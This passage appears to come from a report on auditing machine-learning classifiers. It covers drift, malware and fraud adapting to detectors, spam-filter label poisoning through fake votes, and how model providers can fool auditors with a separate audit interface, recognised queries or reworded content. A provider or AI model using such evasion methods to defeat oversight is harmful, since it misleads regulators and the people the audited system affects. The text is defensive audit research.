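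An audit can therefore become outdated long before its official end date. Facchini recommends a new audit whenever a provider announces that it will retire or redirect a model, or when the identifying code in its responses changes. Auditing after every code change would be impractical, because 163 codes in two months would mean auditing almost continuously. A quick test of the model's behaviour could filter these signals. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a program that sends a model test questions every hour and compares the answers with earlier ones. In trials of five types of deliberate change, it detected all but one change at the next check. The exception, a slight reduction in the randomness of the answers, took 18 checks. An alarm would be a reason to test the model on a labelled sample, and a full audit could follow if the results had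 changed.

### A change log that separates the causes

For any of these comparisons, the auditor needs to know what changed and when. Suppose audits of a benefits classifier found an error rate of 5% in January and 7% in October. The provider had updated the model in between, and critics blame the update for the increase. The log records two other possible causes.

| Date | Entry | What changed |
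|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Provider releases version 1.0; log records its hash, threshold and server settings. Audit of 4,000 random claims under review guide A finds 200 errors. | – |
| 3 April | Reviewers switch to guide B, which treats undated payslips as missing. | Measuring procedure |
| 1 June | Seasonal workers become eligible. | World |
| 15 August | Version 1.1 replaces version 1.0, with the same threshold and settings. | Model |
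| 20 October | Audit of 4,000 random claims under guide B finds 280 errors. | – |

The auditor has kept the January claims and a working copy of version 1.0, and so can change one thing at a time.

| Version | Claims | Guide | Error rate | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | January | A | 5.0% | – |
| 1.0 | January | B | 6.0% | +1.0 point, from the measuring procedure |
| 1.0 | October | B | 8.2% | +2.2 points, from the world |
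| 1.1 | October | B | 7.0% | −1.2 points, from the model |

The update reduced errors on the October claims. The increase came from the new guide and the new claimants. The estimate for the claimants is the least certain (interval about 1.1 to 3.3 points) because it compares two different samples.

Checking the measuring procedure first makes sense because a fault there distorts every later comparison. Li applied this principle to a grading model, which he or she monitored using cases with fixed human labels. If the alarms for the grader and the monitored system go off at about the same time, Li's rule is to attribute the change to the grader. In a test where stricter instructions changed the grades enough to affect both monitors, this rule gave the right cause in 110 of 120 runs. But it can miss a real fault in the system that begins when the grader changes.

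The order of the other steps can matter too. Suppose version 1.1 errs on 6.6% of the January claims under guide B, so the update made the classifier 0.6 points worse on the old mix of claimants even though it helped with the new mix. If the auditor changes the model before the claims, the same 2-point rise splits into 1.0 point from the procedure, 0.6 from the model and 0.4 from the world. Both splits are valid, but the comparison on the October claims is the relevant one for deciding whether to keep the update.

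A log can also omit changes, either through carelessness or because the provider wants to deceive the auditor. The auditor can check for this by running version 1.0 on the January claims again and comparing its decisions with the stored ones. A few differences near the threshold could come from the arithmetic, but many differences would mean that something unrecorded had changed. This check is impossible once the provider has retired a model that only the provider could run. The auditor can still compare the new model's decisions on the old cases with the stored ones, but cannot find out how the old model would have handled the new cases.

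## Adversaries who adapt to the classifier

The seasonal workers in the last example raised the classifier's error rate, but its errors on their claims were not their reason for applying for benefits. Fraudsters, spammers and developers of malware (malicious software), by contrast, see which of their attempts the classifier stopped and choose their next ones accordingly. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that malware developers often revise their programs after seeing the verdicts of detection tools.

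Malware also changes for reasons unrelated to the classifier. Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026) point out in *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* that malware writers fix bugs and add functionality, as other programmers do, and that their development tools change too. Data collected in use therefore reflect both adaptation to the classifier and ordinary drift.

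Adaptation is more dangerous than ordinary drift when a classifier has a rare weakness. Suppose an auditor checks 3,000 fraudulent claims and finds that the classifier caught them all. By the 3/n rule, it could still miss about 0.1% of such fraud. Under ordinary drift, the kinds of claim it misses might become two or three times as common and still hardly matter. But a fraudster who finds one of these kinds has a reason to keep submitting such claims until they make up much of the fraud.

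### Why an audit result does not bound later errors

The argument has three premises.

1. An audit estimates the error rate from a sample of the cases that arrived in a certain period.
2. The estimate applies to later cases only if they come from the same mix as the sample.
3. Opponents see some of the classifier's decisions and choose later cases in response, which changes the mix.

An error rate estimated from a sample does not bound the error rate on later cases, however large the sample was. In an invented example, a classifier misses 5% of one kind of fraud and 60% of another.

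| | Share missed | Claims at the audit | Missed | Claims a year later | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind A | 5% | 900 | 45 | 300 | 15 |
| Kind B | 60% | 100 | 60 | 700 | 420 |
| All fraud | – | 1,000 | 105 | 1,000 | 435 |

The miss rate rises from 10.5% to 43.5%, although the same classifier still misses the same share of each kind of fraud. An auditor who reported miss rates for the two kinds separately could have warned that the overall rate might reach 60%. It could go higher still if fraudsters invented a third kind that the classifier always misses.

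The third premise holds only where opponents can see the decisions, can change their cases, and gain more from the change than they lose by it. An organised group that makes thousands of false claims can learn much more from rejections than somebody who makes only one. Saul and colleagues argue that malware authors can easily change how a file looks, but find it much harder to change what the program does and still cause the harm they want. The premises therefore show only that the error rate can rise after an audit. How likely a rise is depends on the opponents and on which features the classifier uses.

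### What sequential guarantees cover

Some sequential tests allow for changing conditions. The betting test described earlier, for example, keeps its 5% limit on false alarms even if an opponent picks every case.

This is correct, but the guarantee covers only false alarms. It doesn't limit the number of errors before a justified alarm, because the test reacts only to errors that reviewers have already found. With the multipliers used earlier, reviewers must find at least five errors before the stake passes 20, even if those errors are consecutive. If reviewers check one claim in 100, five reviewed errors correspond to about 500 errors in all.

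Waiting for labels adds many more errors than collecting the sample does. Suppose 10,000 claims arrive each week, reviewers check a random 1%, and each review takes four weeks. A new kind of fraud then raises the classifier's error rate from 5% to 20%. The test needs about 32 reviewed claims to detect the change. The classifier makes about 640 errors while those claims come in, and another 8,000 during the four-week wait for the results.

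If fraud is rare, a test of the overall error rate may never detect a sharp rise in missed frauds. The fraud classifier from the first section misses 100 of the 1,000 frauds in a million claims. If it suddenly missed all 1,000, its overall error rate would rise only from 1.01% to 1.10%. The auditor would have to test the miss rate separately. Reviewers also have to choose claims unpredictably, or adversaries could adapt to the selection and the reviewed claims would not represent the rest.

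Monitors that work without labels respond faster, but they can't detect pure concept drift, so adversaries can evade them by keeping inputs looking normal. Solozobov (2026) confirmed that these monitors miss such drift in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, using about 590,000 card transactions with artificial drift.

### Random splits and time-ordered splits

Before release, developers usually test a classifier on a randomly chosen part of their data. For malware, this overstates how well the classifier will work in use, because malware comes in families of closely related programs. If a family has ten variants and the developer randomly puts 90% of all programs into the training set, almost every variant in the test set will have relatives in the training set. In use, new families appear that have no relatives in the training set.

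A time-ordered split avoids this by training on older programs and testing on newer ones. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods by measuring the F1 scores of two well-known detectors, Drebin and DeepDrebin. The dataset contained 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malware.

| Test | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of all five years | 0.85 | 0.84 |
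| Train on 2014, test on 2015–2018 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

The random split also made the two detectors look equally good. Part of the drop in the time-ordered test may have occurred because the detectors learned from one year of apps instead of five. In tests for *AndroTruth* (2025), a smaller malware dataset, models that sort malware into families also did substantially worse on later samples than in random tests.

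*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that a random split tests whether a classifier can recognise more malware of the kinds it has already seen, while a time-ordered split tests whether it can recognise malware that appears later. An auditor of a system in use needs to know the latter.

Kan and colleagues set three rules for a realistic test:

- Every training example has to be older than every test example.
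- Within each test period, the malware and the harmless apps have to come from the same dates. Otherwise the classifier may learn to distinguish old apps from new ones.
- The share of malware in the test set has to be close to the share in real use.

Breaking the third rule alone can double a classifier's F1 score. One version of Drebin scored 0.39 when 10% of the later apps were malware and 0.80 when 90% were. This is the base-rate problem again, since F1 depends partly on precision.

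Following the rules does not guarantee a fair test. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared two datasets that both follow the rules and cover the same years. All five detectors tested scored consistently higher on one of them. In that dataset, an app counted as malware only if at least 15 antivirus programs had flagged it, while the other dataset required four. The higher threshold probably left out malware that is hard to recognise.

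Dates can also be wrong, because attackers can change the creation date stored in an app and old malware sometimes reappears years later. A single dividing date may happen to suit the classifier, which Chow and colleagues call temporal luck. An auditor can guard against this by repeating the test with several dividing dates. Chow and colleagues surveyed Android malware datasets and found that 95% broke at least three of their recommendations.

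### Android malware from 2013 to 2025

In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) assembled a benchmark of just over a million Android apps to measure this decline over a longer period. The apps date from 2013 to 2025, except for 2015, and include 1,380 malware families. The researchers trained four classifiers on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year to test performance within the training period. They then tested the classifiers, without retraining, on apps from 2016–2017 (the near period) and 2018–2025 (the far period). The table shows the results for LightGBM, a model built from many decision trees.

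| Test period | F1 score | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back months of 2013 and 2014 | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The other three classifiers followed the same pattern and missed between 64% and 70% of malware in the far period. The false positive rate improved, so a provider who watched only that rate would not have noticed the missed malware.

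Results varied widely between years, which the averages don't show. The spread of the near results implies that LightGBM missed roughly 20% of malware in 2016 and 80% in 2017. Scores recovered somewhat from 2019 to 2022 and fell again in 2024. The far F1 score also looks worse than it should because the data contain little recent malware, with only 794 examples from 2024 and 23 from 2025. A classifier that caught all 23 but wrongly flagged 1.3% of the 44,640 harmless apps from 2025 would raise 580 false alarms and have an F1 score of only about 7%. The miss rate does not depend on the number of harmless apps, so it is the better measure here, although 23 examples are too few to estimate it well for 2025.

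The size of the drop also depends on the data. When Haque and colleagues ran a similar test on an older dataset covering 2012 to 2018, LightGBM's F1 score fell from 86% to 67% in the near period and 68% in the far period.

Misses rose but false positives did not, as would be expected if malware authors were adapting, because the makers of harmless apps have no reason to evade the classifier. But the same pattern could also appear if the classifier treated anything unfamiliar as harmless, and LAMDA cannot distinguish between these explanations. The malware authors were responding to the antivirus products of their time and had never seen the four classifiers in the experiment. If they could have observed a classifier, its performance might have declined faster.

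### Corrupted labels

Adversaries can also attack the labels from which a classifier learns. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) calls this data poisoning and lists it among three broad types of attack on classifiers. For example, webmail providers let users vote on whether a message is spam, and *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) studied spammers who used programs to make large numbers of hijacked webmail accounts vote "not spam".

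False votes can hide a spam filter's failures while making them worse. In this invented example, 10,000 spam messages arrive each week, and the provider uses the votes both to retrain its filter and to score it.

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Spam that the filter lets through | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Of this, spam with false "not spam" labels | 600 | 3,800 |
| Real miss rate | 10% | 40% |
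| Measured miss rate | 4.3% | 3.2% |

Before retraining, 9,400 messages still have the label "spam", and the filter misses 400 of them (4.3%). The retrained filter has learned from the false labels and lets more spam through, but only 6,200 messages now have the label "spam". It misses 200 of those (3.2%), so the measured miss rate falls even though the real one has quadrupled.

An auditor who used the same votes as reference labels would report an improvement. Neither the correction for random label errors nor confident learning would help much, because the false labels are on exactly the messages the filter misses.

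This attack is harder where staff make the labels, as in a benefits office, but opponents can still affect labels by keeping their fraud undiscovered. The same problem affects LAMDA, which labels an app as harmless if no antivirus program flagged it and as malware if at least four did. Malware that every antivirus program missed is therefore labelled harmless, and a classifier that also misses it is scored as correct.

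Antivirus verdicts also change. When Haque and colleagues rechecked the malware from 2013, 91% of the apps were flagged by more antivirus programs than before. They also found that 5% of the malware from 2017 now counted as benign. The rise in detections for the 2013 apps suggests that some new malware escapes notice at first, so an audit that uses fresh verdicts may underestimate how much a classifier misses. Auditors can get better labels by waiting, but this delays the result.

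### Remedies and their limits

Reviewing a random sample of passed cases is the most direct defence, because opponents cannot control which cases are drawn. In the earlier example, if fraudsters got all 1,000 frauds past the classifier, a review of 3,000 unflagged claims would find about three frauds on average and have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Before the fraudsters adapted, the same review would have found 0.3 on average.

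The loss is large, since reviewing 3,000 flagged claims would originally have uncovered about 250 frauds. Reviewers may also fail to recognise a new kind of fraud, and by the time they have finished, the fraudsters may have switched to another.

Experts can find more of the new malware or fraud by concentrating on cases that look unfamiliar. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a successor to LAMDA, tested two methods that select new apps for labelling and use the labels to adapt the classifier. The table compares the F1 scores of these methods with those of a LightGBM model trained on apps from 2013 and never updated.

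| | 2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier | 91.6% | 40.3% | 35.7% |
| Chen, Ding and Wagner's method, 400 labels a month | 95.9% | 87.0% | 70.5% |
| CADE, 400 labels a month | 92.4% | 52.2% | 20.6% |

The better method nearly doubled the score in the far period but needed 4,800 labels a year. With the same number of labels, CADE did worse in that period than a classifier with no adaptation, although the underlying models also differ. The experiment used labels derived from antivirus verdicts, which were already in the dataset. Real experts would take longer, and Saul and colleagues describe expert labelling as effective but slow and costly. An auditor also cannot calculate an error rate directly from cases selected for being unusual.

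Shorter audit intervals give an opponent less time to exploit a weakness unnoticed. A new scheme that starts at a random moment runs for half an interval, on average, before the next audit, and then continues until the labels arrive. If labels take two months, the scheme runs for about eight months with yearly audits and two and a half with monthly ones. Monthly audits need twelve times as many labels as yearly ones for each audit to be as precise. Going from monthly to weekly audits would more than quadruple the labelling and shorten the scheme's run by less than two weeks. Solozobov adds that financial institutions also need time to check and approve changes to their software, and that the combined delay can reach six months or longer.

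A secret test set prevents opponents from preparing for the particular cases in it. But they can still learn from the classifier's everyday decisions, and a test set that never changes soon becomes too easy. LAMDA's LightGBM model misses most newer malware, yet it would still score 97.5% today on the held-back apps from 2013 and 2014, because neither the model nor those apps have changed. The auditor therefore has to keep adding newly labelled cases. Outsiders also cannot check the quality of a secret test set.

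Retraining repairs weaknesses that somebody has already found. Saul and colleagues used Windows programs from 2019 and 2020 to compare a fixed classifier with one updated monthly. The fixed classifier's F1 score fell from 97.5% to 91% within a year. Over the whole period, it missed an average of 6.4% of malware, compared with 4.2% for the updated one.

Updating a classifier only on new data may not be enough. Haque and colleagues retrained a neural network every year up to 2025 and then tested it on all the years in LAMDA. Its F1 score averaged 88.5% when it learned from all the past data each time, and 72.7% when it learned only from the newest year. Learning from all the data requires more computing power and storage. The averages include years whose apps the network had already trained on, so they do not predict its performance on next year's malware.

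A provider can save effort by retraining only when a monitor detects drift. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, found this almost as accurate as retraining on every new batch. Kalný and colleagues report that in an earlier study, the same approach required training about 40% fewer models and stayed within 0.5% of the accuracy of retraining on every batch. However, Berruz Chungata and colleagues tuned their classifiers on the test data, and the task was to tell malware families apart, not to tell malware from harmless apps. Their monitors also check only the inputs, so an opponent whose inputs still look normal would not trigger retraining.

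Classifiers might need less retraining if they relied on features that are hard for opponents to change. Saul and colleagues built Trident, which combines an ordinary classifier with a language model's analysis of what each program does when it runs. Trident missed 3.6% of malware, and its F1 score was 97.5% both at the start and after a year without retraining. But the language model, Gemini 3, is years newer than the malware in the test, and its training data may include information about some of that malware. This would break the rule that training data must be older than test data.

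Kamol and colleagues' results are less encouraging. LightGBM had a far score of 25.3% using records of what apps did when they ran, compared with 35.7% using features taken from the apps' files. The best combination of features reached 47.9%. The malware in both studies also predates the systems the researchers tested on it, so its writers could not have responded to them.

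## Providers who adapt to the audit

A classifier's provider can adapt to an audit, much as fraudsters adapt to the classifier. Regulators usually announce audits in advance, and a provider may be able to tell an auditor's queries from ordinary ones. It can then give the auditor answers that its users would not get. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) mentions a study of whether Facebook's recommendation algorithm polarised people. Critics later found that the algorithm had behaved differently during the study than before it.

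Such a difference does not prove deceit, because the provider may have changed the algorithm for some other reason, or the auditor's interface may run an older copy of it. Either way, the result does not describe the service that people use.

Most of the theory concerns statistical parity, the gap between two groups in the share of people the classifier flags. A provider can narrow this gap without knowing any correct answers, which makes it easier to fake than an error rate.

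### Results that survive a change of model

In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) consider a provider that passes an audit and then switches to another model. They call an audit manipulation-proof if every possible model that would leave the audited answers unchanged has a gap within a chosen tolerance of the auditor's estimate.

Suppose the auditor knows that the provider uses one of the four models below to screen two men and two women.

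| Model | Man 1 | Man 2 | Woman 1 | Woman 2 | Gap, men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Flag | – | Flag | – | 0 points |
| B | Flag | – | – | Flag | 0 points |
| C | Flag | Flag | Flag | – | 50 points |
| D | Flag | Flag | – | – | 100 points |

An auditor who asks about man 1 and woman 2, and learns that the model flags only the man, can rule out only B. The gap could still be 0, 50 or 100 points. Starting with man 2 is better. If the model does not flag him, it must be A or B. Both have a gap of zero, so one query is enough even if the provider switches between them. If the model does flag him, a query about woman 1 separates C from D.

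Random sampling can give an accurate estimate without this protection. In an example adapted from Yan and Zhang, a classifier can flag any combination of 200 women. The auditor queries 100 of them at random and the classifier flags 60, so 60% is a good estimate for all 200. But the provider can then change the classifier's answers for the other 100, and the true share could be anywhere between 30% and 80%.

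Yan and Zhang describe the best possible deterministic strategy. At each step, the auditor picks the query that leaves the fewest further queries in the worst case. Even approximating this calculation is too hard for realistic sets of models. They also designed a more practical randomised strategy, but it requires training many models.

The definition assumes that the auditor knows which models the provider might use and that the provider sticks to its audited answers. The second assumption is reasonable if the auditor can repeat the queries on the live service later, because a changed answer would show that the provider had switched models.

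### Why flexible models defeat clever queries

In the four-model example, an answer about one person gave the auditor information about the others. This is not so if the provider's models can produce every possible combination of answers. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves that in this case no way of choosing queries beats random sampling, and only the number of queries in each group matters.

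For a finite population, the range of gaps that remain possible after the audit is

range = 2 − (share of men queried + share of women queried).

The range starts at 2, or 200 percentage points, because the gap can lie anywhere from −100 to +100 points. Suppose there are 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the auditor queries 100 of each. The range is 2 − (0.1 + 0.1) = 1.8, so the audit rules out only 20 of the 200 points. To narrow the range to 10 points, the auditor would have to query 95% of the population.

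An auditor who knows nothing about the kind of model the provider uses is in the same position, because any combination of answers is then possible. Godinot and colleagues extend the argument to somewhat less flexible models, which can match any answers on a limited number of audited cases and still separate the remaining people by group with few errors.

Their experiments gave more encouraging results for honest providers. They tried 500 settings of four common model types on three datasets, with random audits of 10% of each dataset. On the two larger datasets, the settings that predicted new cases best were also easy to audit, because those models were too simple to change much outside the audited cases. However, a provider that wanted to be hard to audit could choose a more flexible setting, usually losing less than one percentage point of accuracy. An auditor therefore cannot assume that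 competition for accuracy will keep models auditable.

### How much a limited budget leaves open

In *Fairness Auditing*, Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) calculated how far a provider could widen the gap after an audit with a fixed number of queries. They made the same assumption as in the 2024 theorem, that the provider can use any model that gives the same answers to the audit's queries.

Suppose a classifier flags 100 of 1,000 men and 80 of 1,000 women, a gap of 2 points. A provider could widen the gap by flagging the other 900 men and clearing the 80 flagged women, so there are 980 answers whose change would matter. Each query fixes one answer. If N is the number of such answers, B the number of queries and s the size of the larger group, the gap can still grow by at least

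(N − B) / s.

With 200 queries, all aimed at those 980 people, this is (980 − 200) / 1,000, or 78 points. Verma and colleagues prove that the bound is exact when the groups are the same size, so an ideal auditor could do no better. Random queries would leave room for a larger increase, 88 points, because only about 98 of the 200 would fall on those 980 people.

Auditors normally also want their sample to reflect the current gap accurately, which reduces their protection. Suppose the auditor queries 100 men and 100 women and requires the size of the gap in the sample to be within 5 points of the real one. By Verma and colleagues' formula, the possible increase is then about 87 points, hardly better than with random queries.

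These figures measure what an audit rules out. No sensible provider would go to such extremes, since a fraud classifier that flagged almost every man would be useless. Real models are also less flexible than the theoretical bound assumes. When Verma and colleagues trained the most unequal models they could that still matched the audited answers, the gaps stayed below that bound. For simple logistic regression on the COMPAS reoffending data, about 50 queries left very little room for unequal treatment. The bounds cover a single audit, and repeated audits could leave less room.

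### One interface cannot vouch for the live service

A manipulation-proof audit guards against a provider that switches models after the audit, but not against one that runs two systems at once, one for auditors and one for users. Under recent European laws, platforms often answer auditors through a dedicated interface. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that an auditor who sees only this interface cannot detect any manipulation that meets the audit's threshold.

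Suppose one provider uses a fair classifier for everyone, while a second uses an unfair classifier for the public and runs a copy of the first provider's classifier on its audit interface. Both give the auditor the same answer to every query, so no test of those answers can distinguish the providers, however many queries the auditor makes. The audit can therefore show only that the interface met the criterion.

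Some auditing methods tolerate false answers. The method in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) works if the chance of a false answer is always below one half. A second model breaks this condition because it can give the same false answer every time. The auditor needs evidence from outside the interface to draw conclusions about the live service.

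### Correct answers that the provider has not seen

Auditors may have labelled cases of their own. In the 2025 study, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues analysed an auditor who submits these cases and counts how many answers differ from the labels. A provider that alters its answers to narrow a gap will usually make more errors, so an unusually high count suggests manipulation.

The auditor's labels have to stay private, because a public test set gives no protection. A provider that knows which answers the auditor would find plausible can give a set of answers that is both plausible and fair, if one exists. If none exists, the auditor could have concluded that the provider was unfair without querying it.

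Even with private labels, the auditor has to decide how many errors are too many. Suppose the auditor has 1,000 labelled cases, half of them women, and the live classifier gets 10% of the 1,000 wrong. Good models for the task vary in accuracy, so the auditor becomes suspicious only if the error rate exceeds 15%. The provider could then alter 50 answers without exceeding the limit, even if every altered answer were wrong. If all 50 answers were about women, the alterations could change the share of women flagged by 10 percentage points.

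Garcia Bourrée and colleagues found gaps of about this size in simulated audits using US employment records and photographs of celebrities. The simulated providers could hide 10 to 20 points of difference between groups. Adding labelled cases, up to 5,000, reduced the amount they could hide to zero in only one of four settings, where the classifier had to recognise whether a person was smiling. Good models all do well on that easy task, so the auditor could set a strict limit.

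The method also assumes that an honest provider never exceeds the limit. In practice, an honest provider could exceed it with a mediocre classifier, or with a good one if the auditor's labels were wrong. If the correct labels show no gap between the groups, then according to the theory the auditor has no chance of detecting the manipulation, because evening out the answers does not move them further from the labels.

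### Comparing two sources

Knowing how the live service decided a case is more useful for this purpose than knowing the correct answer. The auditor of a benefits classifier might learn some live decisions from letters that claimants share, then submit the same cases through the audit interface. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give a formula for the chance that such known-answer queries expose a provider that alters some of its answers:

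chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ

Here m/n is the share of answers that the provider alters, k is the number of known-answer queries, and q is the chance that a known-answer query is effective. Such a query is effective unless the provider recognises it and answers it truthfully.

Suppose the provider alters 2% of its answers, and the auditor sends 100 known-answer queries, none of which the provider recognises. Each query has a 98% chance of missing the manipulation. The chance that all 100 miss it is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the auditor has an 87% chance of detecting it. If the provider recognises half of the queries, the chance of detection falls to 64%. It also falls if the provider needs to alter fewer answers. For example, with 400 queries split evenly between two groups, altering two answers, or 0.5% of the total, can hide a gap of one percentage point. With 100 unrecognised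 queries, the auditor would detect this only 39% of the time.

Under the formula, any mismatch counts as proof, so the auditor must know the live answers exactly. If the auditor used the correct answers instead, an honest provider's classifier with a 5% error rate would produce about five mismatches in 100 queries.

Two sources rarely match perfectly, even when the provider is honest. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources*, by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, gives the example of a recruitment company whose audit interface has a field for gender but whose public application form has only a name. The auditor has to guess each applicant's gender from the first name, and the paper's rule for doing this was right for 94.2% of people in a test with French names. The auditor therefore expects some mismatches and looks for more than an honest provider would produce.

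Suppose 6% of comparisons produce a mismatch even when the provider is honest, and the auditor makes 100 comparisons. If the auditor accuses the provider only after at least 11 mismatches, the chance of a false accusation is about 4%. A provider that alters 10% of its answers produces about 15 mismatches on average, and the auditor detects the manipulation 89% of the time. If the provider alters only 2%, the detection rate falls to 15%. It would be 87% if honest answers always matched, because a single mismatch would then be enough to detect manipulation.

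Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the approach on US census data with a classifier that predicts high incomes. It gave women a positive result 24% as often as men, below the required 80%. To appear compliant, the simulated provider had to turn 32% of women's negative results into positive ones on the audit interface. The auditor detected this 70% of the time when it reserved 127 of its 750 queries for comparisons. More comparisons improved detection but left fewer queries for measuring the gap between women and men.

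The provider must have no influence over the expected rate of honest mismatches. If it can persuade the auditor that 15% is normal, 15 mismatches in 100 will look innocent. The provider must also be unable to recognise the auditor on the public service, which is harder to guarantee. Even so, such comparisons have worked in practice. During the 2024 European Parliament elections, researchers found that data from TikTok's official research interface differed significantly from that on its public interface.

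### Hiding the queries

Some manipulation is possible only because the provider can see the auditor's queries. Godinot and colleagues recount a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library. According to Reuters, Meta then ran the same searches and deleted what it found, which made the problem look smaller than it was.

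Their proposed audit hides the queries inside a larger set of cases:

1. The provider and the auditor agree on a large set of candidate cases.
2. The provider records its classifier's answer to every candidate and sends the auditor a short code, computed from all the answers, which prevents it from changing them later.
3. The auditor retrieves the answers to a random selection of candidates using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that lets someone look up an entry in a database without its owner learning which one.
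4. The auditor calculates the gap from the retrieved answers.

The provider can no longer adjust only the answers that will be counted. To be fairly sure of passing, it has to narrow the gap across the whole candidate set, with a margin in case the random selection is unfavourable.

Each lookup took around a thousandth of a second on a database of 128 kibibytes, which could hold about a million yes/no answers. The auditor learns no more answers than in an ordinary audit of the same size.

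Godinot and colleagues calculated how often an auditor would catch a provider trying to hide half of its gap if the auditor had 50 known-answer queries, each with an 80% chance of being effective.

| Data and groups | Ordinary audit: answers altered | Detected | Hidden queries: answers altered | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, by race | 39 of 1,389 | 68% | 156 of 2,778 | 90% |
| Credit card defaults, by gender | 38 of 6,750 | 20% | 152 of 13,500 | 36% |
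| Hate speech, by language | 7 of 18,225 | 1.5% | 26 of 36,450 | 2.8% |

The hate-speech result is poor because the original gap was under one percentage point and the smaller group made up only 8% of the cases, so changing very few answers was enough. Sampling the groups more evenly would help.

The improvement in the other rows is probably overstated, because the calculation uses a number of alterations that is certain to be enough, and a provider could manage with fewer. For COMPAS, the ordinary standard error suggests that about 94 altered answers would give the provider the same 80% chance of passing. The auditor would then detect the manipulation about 75% of the time, only slightly better than the 68% for an ordinary audit.

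A more basic limit is that both sides know the candidate set, so a provider could answer all of it with a separate, fairer model. Hiding the selection would not reveal this, and the auditor would still depend on known answers from the live service. The candidates also have to resemble the cases the service handles, or a good result on the candidates will not carry over to those cases.

### Scores that ignore superficial changes

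A provider can also improve an audit score while answering every query truthfully. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies this problem in systems that recommend posts or videos. Suppose a regulator runs a harm detector on the posts that a platform recommends to children, and requires the average score to stay below a limit. Detectors are sensitive to wording, so two posts with the same meaning can get very different scores. If the platform recommends the lower-scoring version, its average falls, but children see the same harmful content.

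Burnat and Davidson's remedy is to group posts that mean the same thing and give every post in a group the highest score any of them received. One of their groups contains four sentences that express hatred of women with different verbs. If the detector scored them 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.15, all four would count as 0.95, and replacing one with another would no longer affect the average. They prove that no smaller adjustment achieves this without lowering some post's score.

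The adjusted score also limits the share of recommendations that can be harmful. If every harmful group scores at least 0.85 and the average score is 0.20, harmful posts can make up at most 0.20 / 0.85, or 23.5%, of recommendations. With the original scores, where some harmful posts scored only 0.10, the same calculation gives 200%, so it sets no limit. Giving each post its group's average score would also stop the substitution, but would raise the limit to 42%.

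The test of the two scoring rules used an invented catalogue of four harmless and three harmful items, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring version. The simulated platform chose the mix that would engage users most without exceeding the regulator's limit.

| Limit on the average score | Harmful share, original scores | Harmful share, adjusted scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 100% | 1.2% |
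| 0.20 | 100% | 7.4% |

The researchers built the catalogue to expose the weakness, so the size of the effect is poor evidence about real platforms, and nobody has yet used the method on a real platform.

In real use, the main difficulty would be forming the groups. Reviewers have to judge whether two posts mean the same thing, and a chain of posts that each closely resemble the next can connect two that differ in harm. An average rate of agreement between reviewers is not enough to guard against this, because a platform could concentrate its recommendations on the few posts that reviewers got wrong. The adjustment also fails if the detector misses a whole group, because when every version of a harmful post scores below 0.05, the highest score is still low. Burnat and Davidson recommend reporting such groups separately as uncertified. Wordings outside the published groups need a separate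 check.

### The case for deeper access

Godinot and colleagues (2024) concluded that regulators need more than black-box access. Outside evidence can suggest that the audited model also makes the live decisions, but an auditor with the model file and the decision logs can check this directly by rerunning a random sample of logged decisions. The logs could be incomplete, so the auditor would still want to compare them with some decisions from another source.

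Deeper access does not help if the auditor is working with the provider. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) addresses this risk when several auditors share the work. Its system compares each auditor's new reports only with that auditor's earlier ones, so it does not penalise an honest auditor whose results are unusual.

One reason for providers to resist deeper access is secrecy, because someone with enough answers from a model can train a close copy of it. Ajarra and Basu therefore designed queries that compare people from different groups and measure the gap without reconstructing the model. In their tests, the auditor could estimate the gap accurately even though several models were still consistent with the answers. But they also found a trade-off between keeping a model confidential and auditing it reliably.

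Logs of real decisions also raise privacy concerns because they contain personal data, and anonymising the records can make an audit unreliable, as the first section explained.

Cryptography can reduce both concerns. With a zero-knowledge proof, a provider can prove that a particular model produced certain results without revealing the model or the data. Some versions cover the data that a system receives in live use, which would address the problem of separate interfaces. However, the provider has to cooperate, and producing the proofs can take a lot of computing. Running the whole classifier on encrypted queries would remove the need for an agreed candidate set, but it is even slower and often requires changes to the model. Secure hardware is another option if the auditor is willing to trust its manufacturer.

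## Who chooses, pays and informs the auditor

Technical defences against a deceptive provider help only an auditor who wants to find problems. An auditor is independent to the extent that the provider does not control who appoints and pays it, what criteria it applies or what evidence it sees. An auditor can be independent in one of these respects but not in another. For example, the Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test police face-search software, but the laboratory produced its own evidence by searching for people whose identities it knew.

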